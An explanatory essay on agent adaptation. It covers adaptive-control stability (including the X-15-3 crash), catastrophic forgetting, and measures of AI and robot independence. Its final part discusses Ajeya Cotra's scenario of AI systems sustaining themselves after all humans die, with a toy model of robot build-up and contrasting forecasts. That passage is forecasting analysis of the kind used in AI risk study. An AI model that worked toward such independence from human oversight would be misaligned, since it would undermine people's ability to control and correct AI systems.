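Kowshik and colleagues changed the simulated tasks after practice ended. Some changes apply only to certain tasks, so the last column gives the practised robot's success on the same tasks without the change.

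| Change | One demonstration only | With practice | With practice, no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 34.7% | 90.2% | 91.2% |
| Different colours or textures | 31.3% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| Target moved by up to 5 cm | 10.4% | 63.6% | 85.8% |
| Target moved by up to 20 cm | 2.2% | 14.2% | 85.8% |
| Same kind of object, different shape | 6.3% | 29.0% | 92.5% |
| Two objects swapped | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |
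| Different kind of object | 0% | 2.0% | 98.7% |

New wording and colours hurt performance little, with or without practice. Kowshik and colleagues credit the earlier training for this, because the small network added during practice has little capacity to interpret images or language. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't repeat these tests on a policy without the earlier training.

Practice made the grasp more reliable and extended it to nearby positions, and more varied practice extended it further. Gradually increasing the displacement of the coffee pots during practice raised the success rate with displacements of up to 10 cm from 22.7% to 75.3%, about what the policy achieved after 50 demonstrations without practice. But when a task called for a different grasp or route, one demonstration and practice around it were almost no help.

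In all three robot studies, the agent gained most of its perception and basic skills from earlier training. During adaptation, it learned facts about the particular environment, such as how strongly the arm responds, and adjusted its existing skills to fit them. The command-line results are fairly consistent with this, since telling the agents one fact about the environment restored most of the performance they had lost.

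Agents largely learn to adapt through training, though. Kumar and colleagues' robot learned in simulation to interpret half a second of its own movement, and Qwen3-8B's performance fell much less after a change once it had practised on altered tasks. A normal score barely reflects that ability, so a buyer who expects changes should test for it and ask whether the new environment calls for new facts or a new skill. A robot arm with a worn motor may need only a few seconds of movement to correct itself, while one that has to open an unfamiliar kind of box will probably need a demonstration.

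## Does faster adaptation make an agent less stable?

In the robot-arm tests above, GrBAL did worse because it adapted when nothing had changed. A surprising observation may come from a new environment or from chance, and an agent that responds quickly to one will also respond quickly to the other.

### An estimate that follows noisy observations

Suppose an agent keeps an estimate m of some quantity, such as the friction of a floor. Each observation y is the true value plus independent random noise with variance σ². After each observation, the agent moves its estimate a fraction a of the way towards it:

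new m = m + a(y − m).

If the true value suddenly changes, each step leaves a fraction 1 − a of the gap, apart from the noise. After n steps (1 − a)^n of it remains, so the estimate has closed 90% of the gap when

(1 − a)^n = 0.1, or n = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − a).

Once the estimate has settled, its new error is (1 − a) times the old error plus a times the latest noise. The two are independent, so their variances add. If V is the steady variance of the error, then

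V = (1 − a)²V + a²σ², which gives V = σ² × a / (2 − a).

| Fraction a | Steps to close 90% of a change | Steady error variance, as a share of noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 114 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 82% |

When a is small, halving the adaptation time roughly doubles the error variance.

These estimates are noisy, but their errors don't grow. Errors can grow when corrections take effect late, as in a shower where the water takes a while to travel from the tap. If each correction responds to the gap as it was d steps earlier, the system is stable only when

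a < 2 sin[π / (4d + 2)].

With a delay of ten steps, the limit is 0.15. So someone who corrects a tenth of the gap at each step will end up at the right temperature, while someone who corrects half of it will make the water swing between scalding and freezing.

### Controllers that adjust their own settings

In adaptive control, a controller adjusts its own settings during operation. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to the autopilots of the 1950s. Fast aircraft flew in such varied conditions that fixed settings would have limited them to a small range of speeds and altitudes.

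An early method, the MIT rule, changes a setting θ in whichever direction reduces the error e between the machine's output and the desired output:

dθ/dt = −γ × e × (de/dθ).

Here γ is the adaptation gain, which controls how fast the setting changes, much as a does for the estimate.

Suppose a motor turns at speed bθr, where r is the commanded speed and b is an unknown positive number. The right setting is 1/b. The error is bθr − r, and its slope is proportional to r. If γ absorbs the unknown constant, the rule becomes

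dθ/dt = −γbr²(θ − 1/b).

Doubling the adaptation gain doubles the speed of learning, but doubling the command quadruples it. If the loop has a delay, a large enough command could therefore make the controller unstable even if the gain stays the same. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that engineers soon found the MIT rule could cause instability, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the error. The engineers developed other rules that they could prove stable.

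### The crash of the X-15-3

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. Of the three aircraft, only the X-15-3 had an adaptive autopilot, the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes how the MH-96 set its control gain, which determines how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error in the aircraft's rotation. The control gain is different from the adaptation gain. The MH-96 raised the control gain until it detected signs of oscillation, then lowered it. This kept the aircraft as responsive as the autopilot could make it, but close to instability. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the other two or higher, especially during re-entry.

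On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15 to 266,000 feet. About a minute after launch, electrical arcing from an experiment had disturbed the aircraft's systems. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin in an upside-down dive, with enough height left to recover, according to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*. But the MH-96 autopilot then went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself. As the aircraft fell into thicker air, its control surfaces became more powerful, so the autopilot needed to reduce its gain, but the oscillation prevented it from doing so. The aircraft broke up, and Adams was killed.

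The accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift because he was distracted, misread his instruments and possibly had vertigo, and that the MH-96 had then caused the breakup. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reexamined the accident, which it describes as the only fatal flight accident in an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

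Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, blame the organisation more. Nobody had tested the experiment's equipment for flight conditions, and ground control kept telling Adams that all was well despite clear signs of malfunction. They agree that the autopilot's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The autopilot was known to oscillate near maximum gain, and Adams was supposed to switch it off when he changed to manual control but apparently forgot. By their timeline, the oscillation began seven seconds after the spin ended, and the aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

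Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control of the aircraft, while a modern adaptive controller with a proof of stability completed the flight. One difference is that when a control surface is at its limit, the modern controller doesn't adapt to the part of the error that the limit causes. Dydek and colleagues conclude that with such a controller all the X-15 flights would have been safe. That seems too strong, since the 80% figure is an assumption and their simulation didn't reproduce the recovery from the spin.

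The crash is also weak evidence that fast adaptation is dangerous. The MH-96 failed because it kept the control gain close to the limit and couldn't lower it when the limit fell. Lowering the gain faster might have saved the aircraft.

### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

By 1980, engineers had proofs that several adaptive controllers were stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) pointed out that these proofs assume the designer knows how many stages of lag separate the control signal from the output. Real machines always have small extra lags, called unmodelled dynamics, that the designer's model leaves out.

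In the main example, the designer models the machine as responding to control with a time constant of one second. The simulated machine also has two much faster lags, with time constants of about a fifteenth of a second. The controller multiplies the command by one setting, then subtracts the measured output multiplied by a second setting, K. For the designer's model, the ideal K is 1, and the system is stable for every positive K. With the extra lags, a standard stability test shows that the machine begins to oscillate when K exceeds about 17.

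That looks like a generous margin, but a steady disturbance can use it up. Suppose the command is zero and something adds a constant d to the measured output. Feedback reduces the error but can't remove it, and leaves

e = d / (1 + 2K).

The adaptation rule in this case is

dK/dt = γe².

A square is never negative, so K can only go up. It keeps rising as long as there is any error, even though no value of K would remove the error completely. Solving the equation gives the time K takes to drift from its starting value of 0.65 to the limit of 17:

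time = 7,180 / (γd²) seconds.

With γ = 1 and d = 3, as in one of their simulations, that is about 800 seconds. Halving the disturbance quadruples this time, and doubling the adaptation gain halves it. Slower adaptation therefore only postpones the failure. In the simulation, the output looked settled for a long time before it became unstable.

Rohrs and colleagues found that oscillating disturbances also caused drift at every frequency they tried. A command that oscillated at 16.1 radians a second made the system unstable within about 20 seconds. At that frequency, the extra lags turn a correction into a push in the wrong direction. A slightly larger command at 8 radians a second did no harm.

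In an earlier version of the paper, with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that such controllers were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 version allows them where a stable backup controller or some other safety net is available. In a commentary published with it, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström recommended the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". A controller can follow this rule by pausing adaptation when its signals contain too little information, or by adding small test signals.

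Another remedy is to cap the settings. In the example, a cap of 10 on K would stop the drift well short of 17. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that such a cap keeps the error bounded for any bounded command and for a class of unmodelled lags that includes the one in the counterexample. The proof doesn't cover outside disturbances, and a bounded error may still be large. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a much wider range of machines, provided the unmodelled part is small enough relative to the machine's signals. Both results still require the designer to have some idea of how wrong the model could be.

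### Fast estimates and filtered actions

L1 adaptive control, which Cao and Hovakimyan introduced in 2006, lets the controller's estimates change quickly but smooths its actions. An ordinary adaptive controller immediately takes the action v that its latest estimate recommends. An L1 controller moves its actual action u towards v at a limited rate:

du/dt = −k(u − v).

This is a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. It is the continuous-time version of the smoothing rule from the start of this section. *Adaptive and Efficient Model Predictive Control for Booster Reentry* (2021) says that the filter decouples robustness from the speed of adaptation, so only the computer limits how fast the estimates can change.

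But the filter has its own trade-off. The table shows how two filters affect a sudden correction and an oscillation at the frequency that is dangerous in the counterexample.

| Filter rate k (per second) | Time to make 90% of a sudden correction | Share of the oscillation that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 seconds | 12% |
| 20 | 0.12 seconds | 78% |

*A fuzzy logic feedback filter design tuned with PSO* (2018) accepts that a filter with a wider bandwidth (a larger k) has a smaller robustness margin. Adaptation means a change in behaviour, so an L1 controller's adaptation time depends on both its filter and how fast the controller estimates.

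Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, make a more fundamental criticism. Take a machine with state x that follows

dx/dt = −cx + u − θx,

where the designer chooses c but doesn't know θ. The ideal action is u = θx, which cancels the unknown term. The controller estimates θ and recommends v = θx + w, where w is the result of its estimation error. The machine's equation gives u − θx = dx/dt + cx, so the filter becomes

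du/dt = −k(dx/dt + cx) + kw.

The unknown θ has dropped out. Without w, this is a controller with fixed settings that responds to x and to the accumulated total of x, a form of integral feedback. Ortega and Panteley prove that w fades to zero if the system stays bounded. They also prove that if the fixed controller can't stabilise the machine, the L1 controller can't either. According to them, a higher adaptation gain just makes the L1 controller behave like the fixed one sooner.

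Supporters had already acknowledged part of this. Ortega and Panteley quote a 2011 paper by Kharisov, Hovakimyan and colleagues as saying that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller". In reply to other criticisms, *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018) concedes that very high gains can make the controller's equations hard to solve numerically, but argues that this can be fixed. It also stresses that L1 control limits errors during the transition, which ordinary adaptive control doesn't guarantee. Ortega and Panteley object that a central bound on these errors requires the controller's internal model to start in exactly the same state as the machine.

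L1 control has worked in practice. Ortega and Panteley don't find this surprising, because it approaches a fixed controller that is robust and handles constant disturbances well. Their argument is convincing for the kind of machine they analyse, where the filter and the integral feedback seem to contribute most of the stability and fast estimation contributes little.

### How often the environment changes

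*Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2023) used simulated evolution to set how fast agents learn. The agents learned the value of food from its ingredients, some nourishing and some poisonous. The values switched between two sets with a fixed probability at each step. In every generation, the best 10% of agents survived, and mutated copies of them replaced the rest.

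Agents that only had to predict the value of food placed in front of them evolved a very low learning rate when switches were rare. The rate rose steeply as switches became more common, peaked, and then fell slowly to zero. A slow learner has time to adapt between rare switches and isn't misled much by noise. When switches are very frequent, what an agent learns is soon out of date, so it does better to keep its predictions halfway between the two sets of values.

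The smoothing rule shows the same pattern. Suppose a quantity is either 1 or −1 and switches with probability p at each step, and the noise variance is 1. The table gives the fraction a with which the rule best predicts the quantity's next value. An agent that always guesses 0 has a mean squared error of 1.

| Chance of a switch at each step | Best a | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
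| 1% | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.00 |

Giannakakis and colleagues also found that the evolved learning rate rose with the difference between the two environments and fell with the amount of noise. When the environments were similar and the noise was strong, evolution sometimes switched learning off. In agents that had to move to find food, the learning rate only fell as switches became more frequent. Perhaps these agents found too little food between switches for faster learning to help.

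### Learning that erases older skills

A neural network can also get worse at old tasks when it learns a new one. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the network uses the same weights for old and new tasks.

Suppose a network has two weights, x and y. The old task requires x = 1, and the new one requires x + y = 3. The network starts at x = 1 and y = 0. Gradient descent on the new task changes both weights equally, so the network ends at x = 2 and y = 1, which solves the new task but fails the old one. Smaller steps reach the same weights more slowly. If the training also includes examples of the old task, the network ends at x = 1 and y = 2, which solves both.

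*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that a model forgets in proportion to how far an update moves it. Learning slowly therefore helps only if the agent stops, or returns to the old task, before it has moved far.

Some of the movement doesn't help with the new task. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that most forgetting in language models came from the output weights of tokens that rarely appear in the new data. Each text without a given token pushes that token's probability down very slightly. Adam, the standard training algorithm, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so tiny pushes that are always in the same direction produce full-sized steps. K drifted in the counterexample for much the same reason.

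Adam adds a small number, ε, to the divisor that scales each step. If a rare token's gradient is always 0.000001, an ε of 0.0001 shrinks its step to 1% of full size, while a gradient of 0.01 keeps 99%. Raising ε for the output weights alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in each of the seven stable test settings, and the models learned the new material no worse. In these settings, much of the forgetting was therefore an avoidable side effect of the training algorithm rather than a necessary result of learning fast.

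Forgetting can also be slight without any such change. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six language models further on newer web data, and five of them also got better at questions about the period before their original cutoff. New web pages repeat much of what is in old ones, so the models were in effect still training on what they already knew. Training on one narrow job has no such overlap, so *CLaaS* (2026), a system that updates a model from feedback while people use it, also trains the model on stored experience from earlier use.

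Other systems keep new learning apart from old. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates only a subset of a model's weights, called fast weights, during use. *DYNA* (2026) leaves all the weights unchanged and stores new facts in an external database, so they can't overwrite anything in the model. The database can still go out of date, like the notes that agents had to correct in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

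### Where the trade-off can be avoided

An agent with a fixed learning rate can adapt in 22 steps with an error variance of 5% of the noise variance, or in about 3 steps with 33%. An agent that knows when the change happened can adapt quickly and still reach a low error, because it discards its old estimate and averages everything it has observed since. Its error variance is 33% of the noise variance after three observations and about 5% after 19, and it keeps falling with more observations.

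An agent that isn't told about a change has to detect it from observations. By the same calculation as for the courier, telling whether a quantity has shifted by one standard deviation of the noise, with a 5% chance of error, takes at least 5 observations on average. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation takes at least 132. So the trade-off between speed and stability largely disappears for big changes but is unavoidable for small ones, because an agent that reacts sooner will react to more false alarms.

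Delays and unmodelled lags also limit how fast a controller can act on its estimates, and memory can't remove that limit. However fast the controller produces estimates, if it acts on them faster than the machine can follow, its corrections arrive at the wrong moment. Engineers can raise the limit by building a faster machine or a better model of it.

Memory helps most when old environments come back. In the example where a quantity switches between 1 and −1, an agent that uses the best fixed rate for a 5% chance of switching needs about seven steps to close 90% of the gap after each switch. An agent that has stored both values only has to recognise which one applies, and three observations after a known switch are enough to get this right 96% of the time. It can then use that value at once. In an environment it has never met, it has no stored value and can learn only as fast as the noise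 and delays allow.

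## Does a long adaptation period count against independence?

Even an excellent learner may need weeks to adapt to a new environment. Whether this makes it less independent depends on what people mean by independence. They may mean independence from the knowledge its designer put in, from human help while it works, or from surroundings that somebody else keeps in order. An agent can have one kind of independence and lack the others.

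### Independence from the designer

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as lacking autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it perceives.

One example is the dung beetle, whose designer is evolution. The beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still makes the movements of plugging the nest. The sphex wasp does slightly better. It drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes inside to check the burrow. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions.

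By this definition, an agent becomes independent of its designer through a period of learning. Russell and Norvig write that after enough experience, its behaviour can become "effectively independent of its prior knowledge". They seldom expect this from the start, because an agent with neither knowledge nor experience could only act at random. A short adaptation period is not a sign of independence, since the beetle never adapts and depends completely on what evolution built in.

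Very fast adaptation may even suggest dependence on the designer. The four-legged robot described earlier adjusted to new ground in under a second, but it had learned to do so in its designers' simulator.

### Independence from help on the job

Engineers who buy or build robots usually care more about how much of people's time a robot takes up. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out a scheme that US government laboratories, the army and contractors developed together. It scores a machine on the complexity of its missions and environment, and on its independence from humans. The complexity scores give context for the independence score. A washing machine needs nobody during a wash, but hardly anyone would call it highly autonomous, because its task and environment are simple.

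The measures of human independence include the share of mission time people spend intervening, the share of the plan they make beforehand, and the level at which the operator gives instructions, from assigning a whole mission to controlling single motors. The length of an adaptation period isn't one of these measures, so a long one counts against independence only if people have to plan or intervene more while it lasts. The working group had not decided whether learning belongs in the definition of autonomy.

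A related measure is neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine it with the time needed to instruct the robot:

share of a person's time = instruction time / (instruction time + neglect tolerance).

If a robot needs two minutes of instruction and then works alone for 18, it takes up 10% of a person's time, and one person could in principle run ten such robots. In its first weeks in a new building, the robot might work alone for only two minutes after each two-minute instruction. It would then take up 50% of a person's time, and one person could run only two.

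Slowing a robot down raises its neglect tolerance, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A user who doesn't trust the robot will step in sooner than necessary, which makes the robot look less independent.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot may run alone for long stretches, but if its designers have to reprogram it to improve its performance, they are interacting with it too, and this can take far longer than the time the robot runs alone. So a robot that never calls its operator still depends on human help if engineers have to reprogram it for every new building.

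### Independence from supporting surroundings

A robot that needs no instructions can still depend on people to charge it, repair it or pick up what it drops. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off its table. The arm can't reverse this by itself, but a person in the room can quickly put the object back.

One learning method trains an agent to avoid states it cannot escape on its own and to call for help when it predicts that it is stuck. In tests that involved handling objects, the agent needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. The helper also has to label the states in which the agent was stuck. Because a stuck agent stays stuck, the helper only has to find the moment when the trouble began. Repeatedly checking the midpoint and discarding the half that doesn't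 contain that moment takes about 14 checks for a record of 10,000 steps.

Xie and colleagues mainly judge an agent by how good its policy is after a given number of interventions. This is the usual learning curve with interventions instead of time on the horizontal axis. Interventions are probably the better unit for judging independence.

### Does the length matter, or only the help?

There is a reasonable case that a long adaptation period counts against independence. An agent that is still adapting performs below its final level, so it often depends on somebody to check its work or stand by to take over until it has adapted. If the environment keeps changing, the helper may never be able to leave. For example, an agent that needs 50 days of supervision to adapt to a warehouse will always need a supervisor if the owner rearranges the warehouse every 40 days. And in some places, such as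 the far side of the Moon, there may be nobody to help.

The reply is that these are objections to needing help, and an agent can take a long time to adapt without needing much. Suppose a robot spends 60 days learning the layout of a building at night, alone, at low speed. It is a poor worker during that time, but it isn't a dependent one. The help an agent needs in a year while it adapts is

help = new environments per year × days of adaptation in each × share of that time in which someone helps.

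With two new buildings a year and someone helping for 5% of the adaptation time, the robot that takes 60 days to adapt needs 6 days of help a year. Another robot might adapt in 10 days but need an engineer beside it throughout, which comes to 20 days of help a year, more than three times as much.

The reply seems right to me about human help, although the length of the adaptation period still matters. If two agents need help for the same share of the time, the slower one needs more help in total and is less independent. The reply is weaker for independence from surroundings. An agent can spend 60 days making mistakes alone only if the mistakes do little damage, often because someone has put up barriers and removed anything fragile. Otherwise the agent has to adapt in time to survive, and a slow learner may not.

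### Animals that start out helpless

Some animals adapt over a long period with a lot of help. *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* (Sloman and Chappell, 2005) compares precocial animals, which are capable soon after birth, with altricial ones, which start out helpless. A newborn deer can run with the herd within hours. Humans, hunting mammals and nest-building birds can do very little at first, but some of them develop far more impressive mental skills by adulthood.

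Skills tend to be built in when the animal has no chance to learn them, when a mistake would be fatal, or when time is short. A young blackcap migrating alone for the first time has to know the way already, and a wildebeest calf has to keep up with the herd almost immediately after birth. Learning works better in environments that vary unpredictably or are new to the species. Sloman and Chappell suggest this may be why grazing animals have many built-in skills while predators have long childhoods, since grass is much more predictable than fleeing prey.

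Parents that guard and feed their young for a long time are more exposed to predators, have less food for themselves and breed less often. This long childhood lets the young grow into adults that can cope with a much wider range of conditions. A one-week-old deer is far more independent than a one-week-old child, but the child may grow up to live in a desert, a submarine or a city of ten million people, and won't need another long period of care each time it moves.

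Deer and humans differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't prove that a long childhood causes flexibility, and Sloman and Chappell present their main claims as conjectures. They also note that precocial species may have to invest more in their young before birth. Some of the help would then come earlier, much as a developer trains an agent in advance so that it works on arrival.

A long childhood does not mean that an agent is independent of its designer, either. Sloman and Chappell argue that the most powerful learners inherit sophisticated machinery for learning, such as ways to explore through play and to combine small pieces of knowledge into new ones. They recommend building most skills into flight controllers, because mistakes during learning could be disastrous. Robots that care for elderly people, however, should learn on the job instead of going back for reprogramming,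 because their tasks will vary so much.

### Learning with a mentor

A child can learn which berries are poisonous without eating them by asking a parent. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an artificial agent can learn in much the same way. A mentor lets the agent get evidence without taking the risk, which the agent with the untested lever could not do.

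In their model, the agent sees its situation at each step and may ask the mentor to show what they would do there. The agent gets no other feedback, and nobody ever resets it. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same place and then act separately, so it includes all the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap.

According to the theorem, both the regret and the number of requests for help can grow more slowly than time. Suppose, for example, that the number of requests grows as the square root of the number of steps. The agent then asks 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million, so the share of steps with a request falls from 1% to 0.1%. Around step 10,000 it asks about once every 200 steps, and around step one million about once every 2,000. The rate falls towards zero, but the total keeps growing, so the mentor must remain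 available even as requests become rarer.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- What is right in one situation is nearly right in a similar one. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the harm is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot, for example, usually carry similar risks.
- The agent can measure these distances perfectly, so it always knows when a situation is unfamiliar.
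- The mentor follows a fixed rule from a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn.
- The agent can see everything relevant about its situation.

The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do, and it trains this algorithm by asking the mentor for help at random times. It acts on a prediction only if it has seen the mentor take the same action in a situation less than a distance ε away. Otherwise, it asks for help.

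Requests become rarer because each request about an unfamiliar situation either covers a new part of a bounded region or corrects a wrong prediction. The region can hold only a limited number of points that are all more than ε apart, and the algorithm makes few wrong predictions. Regret stays low because a wrong prediction leads to a wrong action only when the mentor has taken that action in a nearby situation, which limits the added risk to L × ε each time.

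Plaut and colleagues choose a smaller ε for longer runs. The table shows how the quantities scale when a single number describes the situation, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| | 10,000 steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Requests for help | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong predictions | 10 | 100 |
| Total added risk (wrong predictions × ε) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
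| Limit on regret (added risk × steps) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last row multiplies by the number of steps, T, because the agent can lose the reward of the whole run through a permanent mistake. Requests and regret both grow as T^(3/4), which is faster than in the square-root illustration. Over a million steps, the agent would make about 32,000 requests instead of 1,000.

Progress is much slower still when it takes more numbers to describe the situation. With n numbers, the exponent is (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For n = 10, the limit on the share of steps with a request falls to 10% only after about 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that growth is "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect giving the agent data in advance to help considerably, though the agent would then rely more on its designer.

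The mentor's rule must also be learnable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that otherwise, in the worst case, an agent must either ask for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Regret here measures the agent against its mentor, so an agent that faithfully copies a bad mentor has no regret.

This agent never finishes adapting, so it would rank as the least independent agent possible if independence were measured by the length of the adaptation period. But the share of time in which it needs help shrinks the longer it runs, so it becomes more independent by that measure. The mentor still has to stay available, because a wrong guess in the next unfamiliar situation may be fatal.

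### Robotaxis in a new city

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has opened in many new cities in 2026, such as San Diego. In early July, it was about to remove the human supervisors from its cars there and in Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, according to Holt (2026) in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that by 2 September Waymo was gradually letting the public ride in San Diego, Tampa and Denver, which brought its service to 14 cities. On 14 October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could download the app and hail a car.

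The first public rides came eight weeks after the news about the supervisors, and the service opened to everyone six weeks later. These 14 weeks were only the last part of the preparation, since the cars had already been driving with supervisors before July.

Not all of the 14 weeks was adaptation, either. Waymo needed approval from California's regulator to carry passengers in San Diego, and *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that approval in mid-August. Waymo didn't need California's approval for Tampa, Florida, yet Tampa opened on the same two dates as San Diego. The dates therefore seem to reflect Waymo's rollout plan as much as any permit or any learning by the cars. They give only a rough upper limit on how long the last stage of adaptation took.

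The launch dates also don't show who did the adapting. The driving software may have learned San Diego's streets from its own experience, in which case the system adapted. It is more likely that engineers studied the supervised drives, corrected the software and tested a new version, because a company that has to show its cars are safe has good reason to test a fixed version before releasing it. If so, most of the adaptation was the engineers', and by Olsen and Goodrich's argument their work counts as human help. The company and its cars together may then adapt very well, even though a single car left alone in a strange city would adapt little.

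Some evidence suggests that Waymo doesn't start from scratch each time. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo evidently doesn't need a separate public launch lasting months to add new streets in a familiar city, although the preparation may have begun long before that week. A better measure would be the hours of engineering and supervised driving that each new city takes. If the fifteenth city takes far fewer than the fifth did, what Waymo learned in the earlier cities is carrying over.

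### Could AI carry on without people?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has proposed a much more demanding standard of independence. Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. The population includes its chips, its power supply and the robots that maintain them. No individual human is this independent of supporting surroundings.

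Cotra points out that ability alone isn't enough for independence. AI systems might be capable of running power stations through robots while people still do most of that work. If the people then died, the AIs might struggle to build the robots they needed before the grid failed, though she adds that they might find a creative solution.

A simple invented model shows how tight this race could be. Suppose the AIs need a certain number of robots to maintain everything they depend on, and can double their robot count every year. If the inherited infrastructure keeps running for D years without enough maintenance, they succeed only if they start with at least 2^(−D) of the robots they need.

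| How long the infrastructure lasts | Share of the robots needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 84% |
| 1 year | 50% |
| 3 years | 12.5% |
| 7 years | 0.8% |

Yearly doubling is a generous assumption, because the robot factories also have to keep working, but the AIs could switch off most of their data centres and so need fewer robots. Power stations that need fuel deliveries would probably fail within months, so most of the adaptation would have to be complete before the people died. Cotra thinks it could be, because she expects companies to race to automate AI production as soon as they can.

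*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Some of Lee's doubts concern robot bodies. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't much use, however good its software. Lee also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Arithmetic supports this. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th.

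Lee also expects the last 1% of the work to be hard to automate. Pairing a specialised machine with a person who loads it or fixes it is often cheapest, and those people work in mines, in crawl spaces and up telephone poles all over the world. He says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to track that number over time, which would be a good direct measure of this kind of independence.

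Lee also has doubts about adaptation itself. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable. She also thinks the systems may be able to learn an unfamiliar task by reading the textbooks, doing it badly at first and improving by trial and error.

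Her reply is more convincing for chip factories than for power. A factory could turn out faulty chips for several years while the AIs ran on the old ones, and they might well learn to fix the problem in that time. But if the electricity failed for long, the AIs would stop running and couldn't learn from the mistake.

### Four questions to ask

One can judge whether an adaptation period counts against an agent's independence by asking who does the adapting, what help the agent uses, whether that help ends, and whether the period starts again in each new environment.

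| Case | Who adapts? | What help? | Does the help end? | Does a new environment restart the period? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human child | The child | Food, protection and teaching | Mostly | Rarely |
| Agent with a mentor | The agent | Demonstrations on request | No, but it becomes rarer | Yes, where situations are unfamiliar |
| Robotaxi in a new city | Probably mostly engineers | Supervisors, testing and new software | Supervisors leave the cars | Partly |
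| AI after the loss of all humans | The AI systems | Infrastructure that people built | Yes, whether or not they are ready | Possibly, with each new shortage |

The length of the period matters most when the answer to the last question is yes. An agent that needs 100 days of help once, and then adapts alone wherever it goes, looks very dependent compared with one that needs five days of help in each new environment. But by the 20th environment both have used the same amount of help, and from the 21st onwards the first agent has used less.
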